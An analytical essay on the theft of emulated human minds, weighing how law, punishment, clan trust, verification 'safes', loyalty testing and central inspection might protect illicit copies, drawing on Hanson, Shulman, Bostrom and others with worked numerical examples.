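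Another reader asked why an emulation wouldn't keep physical control of her hardware, as humans do with their bodies. Christiano called that "plan A". But he expected most emulations to live in dense cities so that they could talk without long delays, and thought this would probably leave them dependent on somebody else's machines. He guessed that they would usually deal with the danger through trust instead of elaborate cryptography, and that most would never use his scheme because of its cost. A worker who earns 1.1 an hour on a rented machine could not afford a building of her own or a twofold slowdown, so her safety would depend on how the machine's owner behaved.

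## What could the law forbid, and whom would it protect?

The law is one way to restrain the owner of a rented machine. No legal system has yet had to decide whether an illicit copy of a mind is stolen property, an infringement of someone's right to control copying, or a person held captive.

As an example with invented figures, suppose a thief copies an accountant's snapshot and starts 1,000 copies of her on hidden hardware. They run at a thousand times human speed, and the police find them in less than four days, after each has lived ten subjective years and worked 40,000 hours. Running a copy costs 1 per hour of work, including the cost of her rest, and an hour of a willing copy's work sells for 2. If the captives produced 70% as much as willing copies, they brought in 56 million and cost 40 million to run, so the thief made 16 million.

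| Legal treatment | Victim | Remedy | What happens to the 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen property | Whoever owns the file | Return of the goods, plus the thief's profit | The owner may run, sell or delete them |
| Breach of a right over copying | The original, unless she has sold the right | An order to stop, plus a fee for the use | A court would normally have them destroyed |
| Abduction | Each copy | Release, back pay, and prison for the thief | They go free, without a home or a job |

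### Stolen goods, pirated software or captives

A firm that paid for the accountant's scan may own her file, in which case property law gives her no claim. If the copies are recovered, the firm gets 1,000 accountants, each with ten more years of experience than the one that was copied. Theft law also fits copying badly, because stealing usually means taking something in order to deprive its owner of it, and the firm still has its file. In 1985 the US Supreme Court decided that bootleg Elvis Presley records were not stolen goods under a federal law on transporting stolen property, although they infringed copyright.

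A right over copying avoids this difficulty because it forbids making the copy even if nobody loses the original. The futurist George Dvorsky included a right "to copy (or not copy) oneself" in a list of rights for emulations. Hanson quotes and criticizes the list in *Random Rights Are Bad*. A willing copy earns 1 an hour above her running cost, so the original might claim 40 million for the 40 million hours worked. A court might award less, because that much extra work would have lowered the price.

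But courts often order the destruction of pirated copies, and here that would mean ending 1,000 people to protect the rights of one. A law modelled on copyright might also miss thieves who don't want money. In 1994 US prosecutors charged a student, David LaMacchia, over a system that gave away popular software, alleging losses of more than a million dollars. The judge dismissed the case, partly because criminal copyright law then covered only people who infringed for profit. Under that rule, a man who copied his former wife to hurt her would not have been a criminal. Congress changed the law in 1997.

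If the law treats the copies as captives, each is a victim. If the court divides the thief's profit among them, each gets 16,000, enough to keep running for about four more years at the same pace. The thief might object that he never took them from anywhere and that they owe him their existence. Parents can't enslave a child on those grounds, and it is hard to see why he could. But the original was never a captive, so a law that forbids only abduction gives her nothing. A law that protected both her and the copies would have to combine her right to control copying with their right to go free.

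The law could also treat uploads as something between property and persons. IEET's *The Right to be Uploaded* describes giving uploads some human rights without personhood, and compares this to the treatment of livestock. The law would forbid harmful alterations and specify when an owner could dispose of an upload. This would stop the firm from deleting its accountants whenever it liked, but they would still have to work for it.

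### End them, free them or send them to the clan?

A court could pause all 1,000 copies while it decides. Storing the paused files would cost almost nothing, so it would be tempting never to restart them. The philosopher Anders Sandberg, quoted by Gizmodo, raised this problem for emulations who have rights but whose lives are not worth experiencing, or who can't express their wishes. He asked when anyone should shut them down permanently, and whether the alternative was to store them indefinitely.

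In an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg suggested that emulations can have "partial deaths", in which they lose only their memories since the last backup. Ending the illicit accountants might be a partial death, because the original is alive and remembers everything up to the theft. But each copy would lose ten years of experience that nobody else remembers, far more than a spur loses when it is ended after an hour. Across all the copies, the loss would be 10,000 years.

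The court could ask the captives what they want. *Rules*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, points out that the law can consult archived and retired emulations about their wishes, or consult a close copy of one who has been erased. The original accountant would be a poor substitute for the captives, since she hasn't lived through what they have. After ten years apart, the captives may disagree with each other, so the court would need to ask all 1,000. Hanson expects emulations usually to have a right to suicide, which would let any captive choose to die.

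Freeing the others costs money. A healthy copy who can sell her work for 2 an hour can support herself, although 1,000 more accountants may lower that wage. Some copies will be too badly hurt to work. Sandberg told Live Science that we would have a duty to care for emulations damaged by flawed early scans, and the case for helping people damaged by a criminal seems at least as strong. The money should come first from the thief's profit, if the police can find it.

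After that, either the clan or the public could pay the bill. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*, Hanson and Hughes (2007) argued about which uploads would count as poor. Hanson pointed out that heavily copied workers are poor if wealth is counted per copy, but belong to the richest clans if a clan's copies count as its wealth. Counting per copy suggests that the public should support the accountants, while counting by clan suggests that their clan should.

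Hanson expects clans to act as units of finance and liability, so many would probably take in their recovered members anyway. But if the law forced them to, a saboteur could steal one file, start a million copies, and leave the victim's clan with a bill of a million an hour. A compulsory insurance scheme, funded by everyone who rents out hardware, would spread the cost and give them a reason to watch for captives.

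The copies could also live more slowly. Running cost is roughly proportional to speed, so 1,000 accountants running at human speed would together cost about as much per day as one running a thousand times faster. At human speed they could talk comfortably to biological humans, but a colleague still running at the old speed would live through a whole day in 86 seconds.

The freed copies also remember owning things. In a 1997 mailing-list message, *Re: Uploading (Who is Who?)*, Sandberg proposed that people who copy themselves should divide their possessions equitably among the copies. That seems fair for someone who chose to be copied. But after a theft, the same rule would leave the original accountant with less than 0.1% of her savings. If she keeps everything, each freed copy has to start again with nothing.

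### The right to be reached, and the right to refuse

Sandberg told Live Science that it will probably be hard to prove whether software can suffer, so it is better to assume that emulated people do. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg 2014) argues, in a passage that Hanson quotes, that human rights depend on dealing with other people and institutions, so emulations need to be able to interact in real time. It adds that contact within a virtual world is not enough, because the physical world can change the virtual one far more than the reverse. Gizmodo's article warns that without legal protection an emulation could be edited destructively or lose control of her virtual body.

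A right to outside contact would be particularly useful against mind theft. An inspector might struggle to prove that a copy was stolen, but could more easily show that the host had cut the copy off from outside contact, and the law could punish the host for that alone. The right would do little against hosts that inspectors don't know about.

Hanson objected to rights of this kind because they remove options. An emulation might be content to live a thousand times more slowly than a human. Requiring her to run at human speed would make her life about a thousand times more expensive, and perhaps nobody would then create her. But he added that there are good reasons to stop emulations from being forced into lives they didn't choose.

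His objection therefore does not rule out a veto over copying. In Hanson's scenario, people who want a new copy of an emulation usually ask her first, and she can learn what job, location and friends the copy would have before she agrees. He thinks emulations with this veto would feel they owned their existence more fully.

One reader replied to Hanson that waivable rights don't remove any options and would hinder only people who create emulations to abuse them. This argument holds only if the waiver is voluntary. A captor can restart a captive until one copy signs, so a court would have to ignore any waiver signed on a machine controlled by the person who benefits from the waiver.

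### Would the law side with the owners?

In his exchange with Hanson, Caplan doubts that emulations would get such rights. He argues that most people wouldn't see emulations as human, so their legal systems wouldn't either. He thinks human empathy exists mainly to encourage cooperation between humans, and extends only mildly to other animals. Without moral or legal barriers, self-interest would lead the humans who first control the copying to keep slaves. He sees little reason for this to change. Treating emulations well would cost more as their numbers grew, and they would be unlikely to rebel because owners would have bred them for docility. He concludes that a large majority would be "effectively slaves". This doesn't trouble him, because he doesn't think they would be conscious.

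Owners would have more reason to resist reform if terror makes skilled staff productive, which Hanson doubts. Caplan replied that the research behind Hanson's view covers workers who are free to quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit, quickly built him a bomb. He admitted that this was one example and that Soviet slaves were normally unproductive, but he attributed their low productivity to camps whose main purpose was to crush enemies.

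Hanson's main reply to the legal argument is that scanning would destroy the brains of the first people scanned, so, according to Overcoming Bias, either they see emulations as human and expect decent treatment, or somebody kills them against their will. He expects the first emulations to be high-earning volunteers in a world that already forbids slavery. He also doubts that sympathy has much influence over courts. According to Overcoming Bias, he reads the law-and-economics literature as finding that efficiency usually decides who wins and that sympathy has a real but minor effect.

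The point about volunteers is good for the first few years. But a volunteer can be wrong about how people will treat her, and her expectations don't bind a firm that buys her file decades later. Legal doctrine might not help her. Marinotti and Lubin (2021), writing about the television series *Upload*, explored how the law could deny personhood to uploaded minds even if they were as conscious, capable and creative as living people. Hanson's appeal to efficiency is less reassuring for captives than for free workers, because economists usually measure efficiency by what people are willing to pay, and a captive has no money.

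Caplan's comparison with animals also has a weakness, since an emulation, unlike a cow, could hire a lawyer or call a relative if her owner let her. Mark Bahner, one of Caplan's readers, thought people would almost certainly view emulations as human, legally and morally. Nobody can test his prediction or Caplan's until emulations exist.

If Caplan is right, the law would still punish mind theft, perhaps severely, because owners would insist on it. The police would return the 1,000 accountants to the firm, which could lawfully set them to work under the same threats. If Hanson is right, the law would protect an illicit copy once somebody found her. But he concedes, in a review of slavery on Overcoming Bias, that if the law allowed slavery, copies of one productive emulation could fill the whole slave sector. So one country that permits slavery might be enough to create a legal market for a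 stolen accountant.

The law professor Peter Salib makes a more recent argument for rights that relies less on sympathy. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), he argues that how highly capable AI systems treat people will depend partly on how people treat them. AI systems are property by default, which he thinks increases the risk of catastrophe, and he would give sufficiently capable ones a small set of rights in private law, which covers matters such as contracts and property. He does not discuss emulations, but the argument applies to them fairly well, since an emulation who can sue her host has less reason to sabotage him.

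In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman warn against simply applying current human norms to digital minds. A court can order a kidnapper to let his victim go home, but that remedy is harder to apply to the accountants, because all 1,000 of them remember the same home.

### Questioning a snapshot

Suppose the thief is an emulation himself, and claims he thought he was buying lawful copies. *Rules* suggests using an archived copy from just before a key event to infer what someone knew and intended. The police could run a snapshot of him from an hour before the purchase and ask what he was about to buy. The copy might lie, but Hanson thinks even shallow mind reading would help the law detect lies and intent. The police could also question other copies of the thief. Sandberg noted that copies have privileged information about each other, which makes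 them obvious witnesses.

If investigators interview a copy repeatedly, as a captor would to extract secrets, even an innocent copy may eventually confess. A court would have to limit the number of interviews and see a record of every one, including those in which the copy denied everything.

The police might use spurs, temporary copies of officers, to find captives. Hanson describes such a copy searching private data in isolation and ending if it finds nothing illegal, so that outsiders learn only that it found no violation. A hosting firm could let a spur examine every mind on its machines, along with its customers' secrets, without revealing those secrets to the officer who sent it.

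The host has to trust that the spur really ends and that nothing else leaves the room, while the police have to trust that the host has shown the spur every machine. The police also need the spur to be very accurate. Suppose they search a million machines, ten of which hold captives, and the spurs find every captive but wrongly report 0.1% of innocent machines. The police get about 1,000 false alarms and 10 real ones. If a second spur checks each alarm and makes independent mistakes, only about one false alarm remains. A second copy of the same officer may well repeat the first one's mistake, so the second spur should come from a different clan.

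### Which copies should go to prison?

In 1994 Hanson asked which copies society should punish for a crime that one of them commits. The answer depends partly on whether the copies were made before or after the crime.

If the thief copies himself after stealing the accountant, every copy remembers doing it. Conscious Entities (2015) imagines a robot whose program commits a crime and then moves into a new body. The robot still seems guilty after the move, but if someone loads the program into many bodies, punishing them all for what one robot did seems odd. If the law punishes only the original thief, he can make a copy to enjoy the money while the original serves the sentence. If 50 copies divide a 50-year sentence, each serves one year. Giving each copy the full sentence closes both loopholes but imposes 2,500 years of prison for one crime.

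*Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* argues that theories of criminal punishment need an account of identity that allows one person to become two. A court could then treat every copy of the thief made after the theft as the person who committed it, but would still have to decide how much punishment each copy deserves.

If the copies split before the crime, most of them did not commit it. In *Re: Forks, Duplicates, and Justice*, Hanson (2001) wrote that the others should clearly go unpunished if the split happened too long ago for the original to have foreseen and prevented the crime. He thought the question was more open if the original could have prevented it, and that the case for punishing a duplicate was stronger if the duplicate was easier to find. Lee Corbin, whom he was answering, had suggested considering punishment for all close duplicates when a crime came from shared beliefs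 or ideology, which would punish people for beliefs they had not acted on.

Courts already face a small version of this problem. Dillbary and Miceli (2023) describe a 1999 rape in Michigan in which DNA evidence pointed to identical twins but couldn't show which was guilty, so both remained free. If emulations also went unpunished whenever the evidence couldn't tell them apart, a large clan could hide a criminal among thousands of members with the same face and habits. Fining the clan would give it a reason to watch its members and hand over the guilty one, but innocent members would pay too.

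Hanson's test gives a clearer answer for the stolen accountants. If the thief made them falsify accounts, the original is not responsible, because she didn't know they existed. Some of the copies might have to show that they acted under threat.

### Why hidden copies weaken the law

A common rule in the economics of crime says that a penalty deters a thief who cares only about the expected result if

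penalty × chance of conviction > gain

The thief in the example gains 16 million. If he expects a 50% chance of conviction, a penalty above 32 million should deter him. If the chance is 1%, the penalty has to exceed 1.6 billion. A fine can't take more than he owns, and the threat of deletion deters him less if he has hidden a backup of himself.

Running a captive mind faster makes conviction less likely. Suppose the police have a 1% chance of finding the hidden machines on any given day, and always convict the owner if they do. At human speed, ten years of captivity would take about 3,650 days, and the police would almost certainly find him. At a thousand times human speed, the same ten years would take 3.65 days, and they would have a 3.6% chance. The penalty would then have to exceed about 440 million to deter him. Evidence left behind after he switched the machines off would improve their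 chances.

Hanson suggests that more efficient law might use less prison and more blackmail. A technician who discovered the hidden machines could then legally demand money for keeping quiet, which would work like a private fine and make the crime less profitable. But the thief could pay him and carry on, and the 1,000 accountants would remain captive. A reward for reporting the machines would reduce the thief's profit in a similar way and also free the accountants.

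Very harsh penalties may endanger the captives. If the thief faces the maximum penalty, he has nothing to lose by deleting all 1,000 copies when the police arrive, which would also destroy much of the evidence. The law could halve his penalty if he hands them over unharmed. That would give him a reason to keep them alive, but if he expected the reduction, the police would have to be twice as likely to catch him to deter the theft.

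## How would emulations decide whom to trust?

A court can punish a dishonest host only after he has stolen an emulation and been caught. An emulation therefore has to decide beforehand who may run her, who may store her snapshots, and whether to believe someone who claims to be her copy.

### Hosts, archives and returning copies

People often judge a business by how it treated earlier customers. This works badly for hosts, because a customer who has been secretly copied doesn't know to complain. A host with a clean record may therefore be honest or may have hidden his thefts well. Suppose a host expects to earn a million from honest business and would lose it all if anyone caught him copying a customer. If her secrets are worth 50,000 to him, the fear of losing that business deters him only if he thinks the chance of being caught is at least 5%.

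A clan could improve its chances of detecting theft by giving each travelling member the password to a different decoy account, supposedly kept for emergencies, and watching for logins. A login would point to the host that leaked a copy of the member given that password. She should believe the account is real, because otherwise a captor could question her until she admitted that it wasn't. The trap would not catch a thief who wanted only her labour.

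Hanson expects clans to buy shares in firms, which would help clans and firms trust each other and make clans more willing to place workers on a firm's premises. A part-owner can demand inspections and loses money if a scandal ruins the firm. But a technician who steals a copy of a worker still keeps the whole gain. Hanson also expects the most productive clans to discriminate against less common ones, so a member of a small clan may have to rely on hosts in which her clan owns no shares.

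An emulation who stores a snapshot of herself with an archive company has to trust it to keep the file intact as well as secret. She can compute a hash of the file beforehand, and the hash would almost certainly change if anyone altered even one bit. But she won't be running when the check is needed, so somebody else has to compare the hashes before starting her. She also can't verify that the company has deleted an ordinary digital file, so she has to go on trusting it after she stops using it.

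Judging a copy is harder. Suppose a woman arrives at a clan's office and says she is a member returning from a month's work elsewhere. She knows the family jokes and every password in use on the day she left. This is strong evidence that she descends from one of the clan's snapshots, but it doesn't show who has been running her since. A thief could have run a stolen snapshot, found a crude change that made her easier to manipulate, and sent her home. If he made the change to a snapshot taken before she met him, she would sincerely say nothing had happened to her.

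The clan could learn more by replaying parts of the month than by comparing her with an old snapshot, because a month of ordinary life changes a brain too. If it had hourly snapshots and a record of everything she saw and heard, it could start one snapshot, feed it the next hour's inputs, and check whether it ended up identical to the next snapshot. As long as the hardware corrects or records its random errors, a mismatch means that somebody altered her or the record. Replaying every hour would double the computing needed for the month, but replaying a random 5% of hours would have only a 5% chance of finding a change made in a single hour. If the thief had changed her views only by talking to her, everything would match, though the clan could still read what he said.

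### Records of who copied whom

Hanson expects emulations to have verified identities and reliable copy records. To support these, an emulation and a witness could sign an entry whenever she makes a copy, recording the time, the machine, the purpose and a public key for the new copy. The matching private key would be kept in a separate device, because anyone who stole the copy's memories would also get any key stored in them. An illicit copy would then know the clan's history but couldn't sign as one of its members unless the thief had also taken the device.

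The record lists only the copies that somebody chose to enter. It can expose an impostor, but even if it is complete and every entry is valid, a captive copy could be running on a hidden machine. The people who sign the entries also have to be honest. *Authenticity and Integrity in the Digital Environment*, an essay on digital records, argues that precise definitions of those two properties lead back to questions about trust and identity. A valid signature on an entry shows that someone used a certain key, but the clan still has to know who.

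Relying strictly on records could be cruel to victims. A captive who escaped and returned home would have no entry in them, and her relatives would have good reason to treat her as a possible trap. They could give her somewhere to live while keeping her away from their secrets.

Hanson expects emulations to trust their clans deeply. A clan has a lot of experience of how its members behave, so it may notice when one of them acts strangely. But an altered copy would benefit from that trust until somebody noticed the change.

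### Proving that a host is secure

A customer wants to know how a host protects the minds on his machines, but the host doesn't want to reveal his defences to potential thieves. Hanson proposes a "safe", which he calls a "box" in his Overcoming Bias post *Bits Of Secrets*. The host and the customer each send a spur into an isolated machine, where the host's spur explains the defences and the customer's spur decides whether the explanation is convincing. The machine outputs only that yes or no, and its operator then erases everything inside.

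Suppose a customer wants to know whether copying her would take at least two dishonest employees. The host sends a spur of his head of security to meet a spur of the customer, and they agree that the session will last eight subjective hours. The head of security shows the customer's spur the floor plans, the names of the chip suppliers and the report on last year's break-in. The customer's spur spends the rest of the session looking for a way that one employee could do it alone. If she can't find one, she answers yes. The original customer then knows that someone with her own mind and priorities has seen the details and been satisfied, but she doesn't learn the details herself.

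The fixed length matters because the time at which the safe opens could otherwise leak information. If it opened as soon as the spurs had finished, and outsiders timed it to the minute, there would be 480 possible times, enough to carry almost nine bits. Hanson warns that a spur could also smuggle out secrets in a more detailed answer, such as a degree of confidence. The spurs' choice of reference material could also reveal something if outsiders can tell which sources somebody has recently used. He therefore recommends a standard period, unobservable access to a standard library, and a one-bit answer.

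The host's spur might also threaten her, for example by revealing that the firm has committed to hurting her if she says no. Hanson suggests adding an independent judge who is hard to hurt and can make the safe return "void". The safe then has three possible answers, which can carry about 1.6 bits.

Small leaks can together reveal a whole key. A thief posing as 128 customers could tell each spur to ignore the question and answer with a different bit of a 128-bit key. The host should therefore show the spurs how his system works but not his actual keys.

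How much should a yes reassure her? Suppose she thinks 60% of hosts are secure, and that her spur would approve 95% of the secure ones and 20% of the others. Then

chance that the host is secure after a yes = (0.6 × 0.95) ÷ (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 88%

If a spur from another clan, equally accurate but making independent mistakes, also approves, the chance rises to about 97%.

If each spur costs 1 an hour to run, a session with three spurs for eight hours costs 24, and separate sessions for 1,000 customers would cost 24,000. Hanson suggests letting people bet on what a safe would return and running only a small share of the sessions. If the host ran 2% of them, the cost would fall to 480, and only 20 customers would have to send a copy of themselves into the machine.

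### What the customer still has to trust

Her spur can find a mistake in the floor plans, but she can't walk round the building to check their accuracy. The host could show her a video feed, but he could fake it. An inspector who visited without warning could sign a report for the spurs to read, though the customer would then have to trust the inspector.

A more serious problem is who owns the safe. To find out whether a host would steal her, the customer has to put a complete copy of herself on a machine, and if the host owns that machine, he can keep the copy. He could also rerun the session from the same snapshots, changing his sales pitch slightly each time, and release only the session in which she said yes. The answer wouldn't show how many sessions he had run. If her clan owns the machine instead, the host has to worry about his own spur and his secrets.

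They could use a third party's machine, though both would have to trust the third party to run the session only once, report the true answer and erase the spurs. A tamper-resistant counter like the one in Christiano's scheme might prevent repeats, but they would have to trust its manufacturer. Using a third party could still be an improvement, since a few well-known safe operators would be easier to watch than thousands of hosts. But the host could dismiss his guards after the session, so the customer would be relying on an answer that might no longer be true.

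### Loyal copies instead of courts

Shulman suggested another way to protect a trained mind: making sure that nobody with access to it wants to misuse it. Suppose 100 copies of a specialist each earn 3 an hour and cost 1 an hour to run. If one of them makes an extra copy, every copy's pay falls to 2.97 an hour. The new copy earns 1.97 above her running cost, but the original 100 each lose 0.03, so the group is about 1 an hour worse off. A copy who cares only about herself and the new copy would still make it, but one who cares about the whole group would choose not to, without a court having to stop her.

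Shulman thought such loyalty could rest on many different beliefs. Some emulations might think they survive as long as a similar copy does. In a survey he cited, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a teleporter that destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Others might think deletion ends them but accept it anyway, as a soldier accepts death for her country. Even an emulation who cared only about copies descended from her would want those copies to care about each other, so she would have a reason to make them more loyal than she is.

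Shulman proposed checking emulations' loyalty through psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of their software. A clan can put many copies of the same snapshot through different temptations, much as a thief would, before giving any of them access to something valuable. If a copy would give in to one temptation in 1,000, it has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 independent tests. About 3,000 tests would give the clan a 95% chance of discovering the weakness, provided its testers were as inventive as a thief. The copies might also behave well because they suspected a test.

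Observing an emulation's software would help most if somebody knew what loyalty looks like in a brain, but that is doubtful because Hanson assumes brains are poorly understood. The clan could record copies that had failed its tests and look for patterns that distinguish them from the rest, but a copy who betrayed the clan for a new reason might not show those patterns.

Loyalty can also fade with experience. To prevent this, Shulman proposes letting each copy work for a short time, then deleting her with her consent and replacing her with a fresh copy of the same tested snapshot. This would also limit the damage a worker could do if a thief had altered her, since she would be deleted by the end of her shift. But every replacement would have the same weaknesses, so a story that won over one would probably win over the rest.

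### Hanson's reply

Hanson doubts that shared values would be so easy to achieve. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, he suggests that Shulman pictures a mind's values as a small file that is easy to duplicate. In a large mind, values may be hard to separate from everything else, and copies who adapt to different jobs may develop different values along with different skills. Finding and removing those differences could take a lot of resources. Resetting every copy to one snapshot avoids this but erases what they have learned since, and the version that is best on average may be much worse at each job than the best specialist. Hanson adds that evolution has already adapted human minds to loyal teams, so making them more loyal might reduce their mental agility.

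One reader replied that the copies need to share only one value, which is to put the group's needs, as its leaders express them, above their own lives. That might be cheaper, but it would make the leaders an attractive target, since a thief who could forge their orders could tell a loyal copy to hand herself over.

Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade would achieve most of the gains that Shulman attributes to shared values. Emulations can agree to the terms of a copy's life before she exists, including what she will own and that her life will end when she can no longer pay for it. Even perfectly loyal clans would need property rights to stop other clans' copies from robbing or enslaving them. Once those rights exist, he argues, applying them within a clan requires little extra.

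Hanson is clearly right about theft by outsiders, because loyalty within a clan gives a burglar from another clan no reason to stay away. Shulman's argument is stronger on theft by insiders. Property rights work well for farmland, one of Hanson's comparisons, because a farmer notices when someone else harvests his field. But a copy may be able to sell her own file without anyone noticing, and a contract forbidding the sale doesn't restrain her if she expects to get away with it. Applying the law within a clan may cost little, but only because many of the thefts would go undetected.

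Protection against theft requires loyalty only from the people who can access a particular file, whereas much of Hanson's reply concerns whether shared values could unite a whole civilization. In a note added to his post, he accepts that copies of the same intensely trained emulation would agree on values more easily. These copies also carry the training that a clan most wants to protect, so the two arguments differ less on theft than on most other disputed points. A clan would sensibly use loyalty tests for its own members and the law against everyone else.

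### Outrage and charity

Hanson expects mind theft to inspire great moral outrage and charity efforts. Caplan, writing on Econlib, doubts that humans would feel much sympathy for emulations. His doubt matters most in the early years, while humans still make the laws. Later, most people would be emulations, and any of them could be stolen.

Some kinds of mind theft may anger people more than others. Econlib describes a laboratory experiment in which participants could take a digital disc while its holder kept the original and all its value. They didn't call this stealing, and one reasoned that "disks cant be stolen so everyone take copies". A disc can't suffer, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people would react to captive minds. But it suggests that they might sympathize less with an emulation whose file had gone missing than with one whose copy was known to be in pain. The outrage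 might also fade. In his review of slavery on Overcoming Bias, Hanson counts moral censure among the things that discourage slavery today, but says he can't offer much assurance about future attitudes.

In *AI and Trust*, Schneier names four systems that make trust possible: morals, concern for reputation, laws and security technology. He thinks laws and security technology scale better because they let strangers cooperate, while morals and reputation depend on personal connections. Outrage could therefore help most in places that the police rarely see but a few people know well. Suppose five technicians know about a hidden machine full of captives, and each has a 10% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it is about 41%, rising to about 67% if outrage doubles each technician's chance to 20%. A thief could avoid much of this risk by employing only copies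 of himself, who would probably all make the same choice.

Outrage would also make false accusations more dangerous, because a rival could use one to ruin an honest host. People would need to demand evidence before boycotting a host, even though evidence of mind theft is hard to find.

Charities could pay for what a court order doesn't provide, such as investigators to look for captives and hardware to run those they rescue. They would have to be careful about ransoms, since a thief who received 100 for one captive could start another copy from the same file and ask for 100 more.

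## Does the risk of theft favour central control or fortified enclaves?

Public outrage can't help captive emulations that nobody knows about, and a thief who works alone on a hidden machine doesn't have to worry about informers or boycotts. A single central authority with the power to inspect and police all hardware that might run emulations could search his machine along with everyone else's. Alternatively, emulations could try to keep him from getting the file by living in enclaves, communities that own and defend their own hardware and admit no outside inspection.

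No author defends either answer in exactly this form. Bostrom and Shulman provide much of the argument for inspecting all hardware, but don't say that one body should do it. Chomanski argues against relying on a single protector, but he favours competition between protectors and doesn't propose sealed communities. Comparing the two answers means extending arguments these writers made for other purposes.

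### Why inspection would have to reach everywhere

Bostrom and Shulman tentatively argue that society needs to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house digital minds, including privately owned computers. Their reasons fit mind theft closely. Someone could create, imprison, copy or murder a digital mind inside a computer without anyone noticing, so they suggest a counterpart to child protective services. They also point out that a state's wealth might consist largely of what its trained minds know, which it could lose through a single act of piracy.

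Inspecting only some of the world's computers would achieve little, because someone who already has a stolen mind can choose where to run it. If inspectors cover 99% of computers, he will use the other 1%, and can start as many captives there as the hardware will hold. A single country that kept inspectors out could hold captives copied from people in all the others.

Inspection can be cheap, at least on machines the inspectors know about. Suppose they check each machine for one hour at random times, on average once every 730 hours (a month) as its emulations experience time. That adds about 0.14% to running costs. A thief who questions captives for a total of 5,000 hours, whether on one machine or thousands, can expect about seven inspections and has only a 0.1% chance of avoiding them all. But a thief who needs only eight hours has about a 99% chance of finishing before anyone looks. Random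 inspections would therefore make slavery risky, as long as inspectors can recognize a captive, but would usually miss a deception that succeeds quickly.

Shulman imagined much closer supervision, with as many as one police copy for each resident. If the police ran as fast as the people they watched, this would double the cost of keeping everyone running. A common worker who earns 1.1 times her running cost couldn't pay for that supervision.

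### Inspectors from rival states

A single world police force would need every state's trust, which is unlikely at the start. Shulman described a way for states to inspect each other without it. He imagined two states that distrust each other, each governed by copies from its own superorganism, and a treaty that restricts dangerous technology. Applied to the northern of the two, his scheme would work like this:

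1. The south and the north each contribute copies to a joint team, which works inside northern territory.
2. The team runs inside an open-source program that protects its members from tampering, and all of them can check what it sees and hears.
3. The team observes and tests the north's residents for breaches of the treaty.
4. Each member has an independent way to alert the outside world, so the northerners can't silence the southerners.
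5. Messages to the outside are short and public, which leaves little room for a hidden code.
6. The members regularly return to earlier snapshots, so they forget what they have seen.

The north can then let southern inspectors into its most sensitive buildings without giving the south a plan of attack. Shulman's one exception is that the south may use what the team learned if it needs to punish a breach.

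He designed this to control technology, but the same team could look for illicit copies by comparing the minds it finds with the records of lawful copying. Rewinding the inspectors would make that harder. A thief could move his captives to a building that the team had searched the day before, and inspectors who had forgotten that day wouldn't notice that they were finding the same minds again. They could keep a log inside the building, sealed to everyone else, but the north might then try to break into the log.

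The southern inspectors are also tempting targets. They run on a machine in the north, so the north might copy one and practise lying to the copy. Regular rewinding makes this worse, because the real inspector keeps returning to the state that the north has practised on. The south would do better to send its own guarded hardware and vary which clans it sends.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an inspector's source code might be public so that everyone could verify how it works. This makes sense for a program written from scratch, but publishing an emulated inspector's code would mean publishing her mind, and the north could then copy it without having to steal it.

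Even if a treaty's members all keep to it, they still have to deal with states that refuse to sign. Shulman noted that restrictions on emulations could be costly enough to affect competition between countries, and that a country without them might quickly pull ahead. If the members doubled their economies every five weeks and a holdout doubled its own every four, the holdout would have grown about six times as much after a year. It might also pirate the members' trained workers and avoid the cost of training its own.

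Shulman thought that adding more and more parties to such a scheme could produce a singleton, a world with one highest decision-making authority. He considered it plausible that emulations would try to create one if they could, to escape competition severe enough to force them to accept risky changes to their minds. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that species and human organizations achieve much less loyalty and agreement on values at large scales than at small ones. He thought Shulman had shown, at most, that emulations might form somewhat larger organizations than people do now.

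That reply counts more against Shulman's uniform police forces than against his joint teams, which work because their members want different things and watch each other. Hanson has another objection that applies to both. He accepts that strong global coordination could regulate copying, but says this would need strong surveillance, "which is hard to manage".

### When the authority becomes the thief

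A central authority whose inspectors can read every mind could also copy them all. It could therefore steal minds on a larger scale than any criminal could, and there would be no other police to investigate it.

Shulman wrote that billions of copies of one tested snapshot could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force. He thought they could protect a liberal democratic constitution or "create an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Dictatorships can end when the dictator grows old or his soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd. A totalitarian regime of copies might be permanent because an emulated dictator could restart himself from a snapshot and replace his soldiers every few hours with copies who had never seen the crowd.

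Hanson also expects strong central rulers to be more feasible among emulations than among humans. A ruler could run faster than his subjects and put his own spurs in positions of trust. He could also use the yes-or-no answers from safes to reassure citizens who doubted him, but they wouldn't learn much from a safe he owned.

An authority created to stop theft would find other uses for its access to computers. Bostrom and Shulman list rules it might enforce inside them, including minimum wages, worker safety standards, and laws on gambling, prostitution and drugs. It could also decide who may be copied. In their debate about uploads, Hanson and Hughes disagreed about how far governments should intervene. Hanson said keeping upload wages well above the cost of making uploads would require population controls "far more Draconian" than China's at the time, because most uploads could never be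 allowed to exist. Hughes wanted strong regulation to slow the change, but he also complained of "unaccountable elites" who controlled his political institutions. A body that could find every illicit copy would give such elites a means of surveillance.

Chomanski objects that if ordinary people can't be trusted with power over emulations, neither can the officials meant to protect emulations, who are ordinary people too. He cites studies that found no effect on children's wellbeing from compulsory reporting of abuse and investigations by child protection services. The comparison is loose, because a service can fail to improve children's lives without harming them, and children can't be copied. But the studies do suggest that creating an inspectorate doesn't guarantee protection.

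Central inspection also conflicts with the cryptography that emulations might use to protect themselves on hostile hardware. Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that wider use of cryptography could make some things easier to hide. If a thief ran a stolen emulation in encrypted form, an inspector would see only scrambled data. An authority that had to inspect every mind would probably ban encrypted emulation or demand the keys, which would leave emulations with no protection if the authority turned on them. Encrypted computation is currently too slow to make encrypted slaves profitable, so a ban might do more harm than good until it becomes much faster.

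### Would power use give a thief away?

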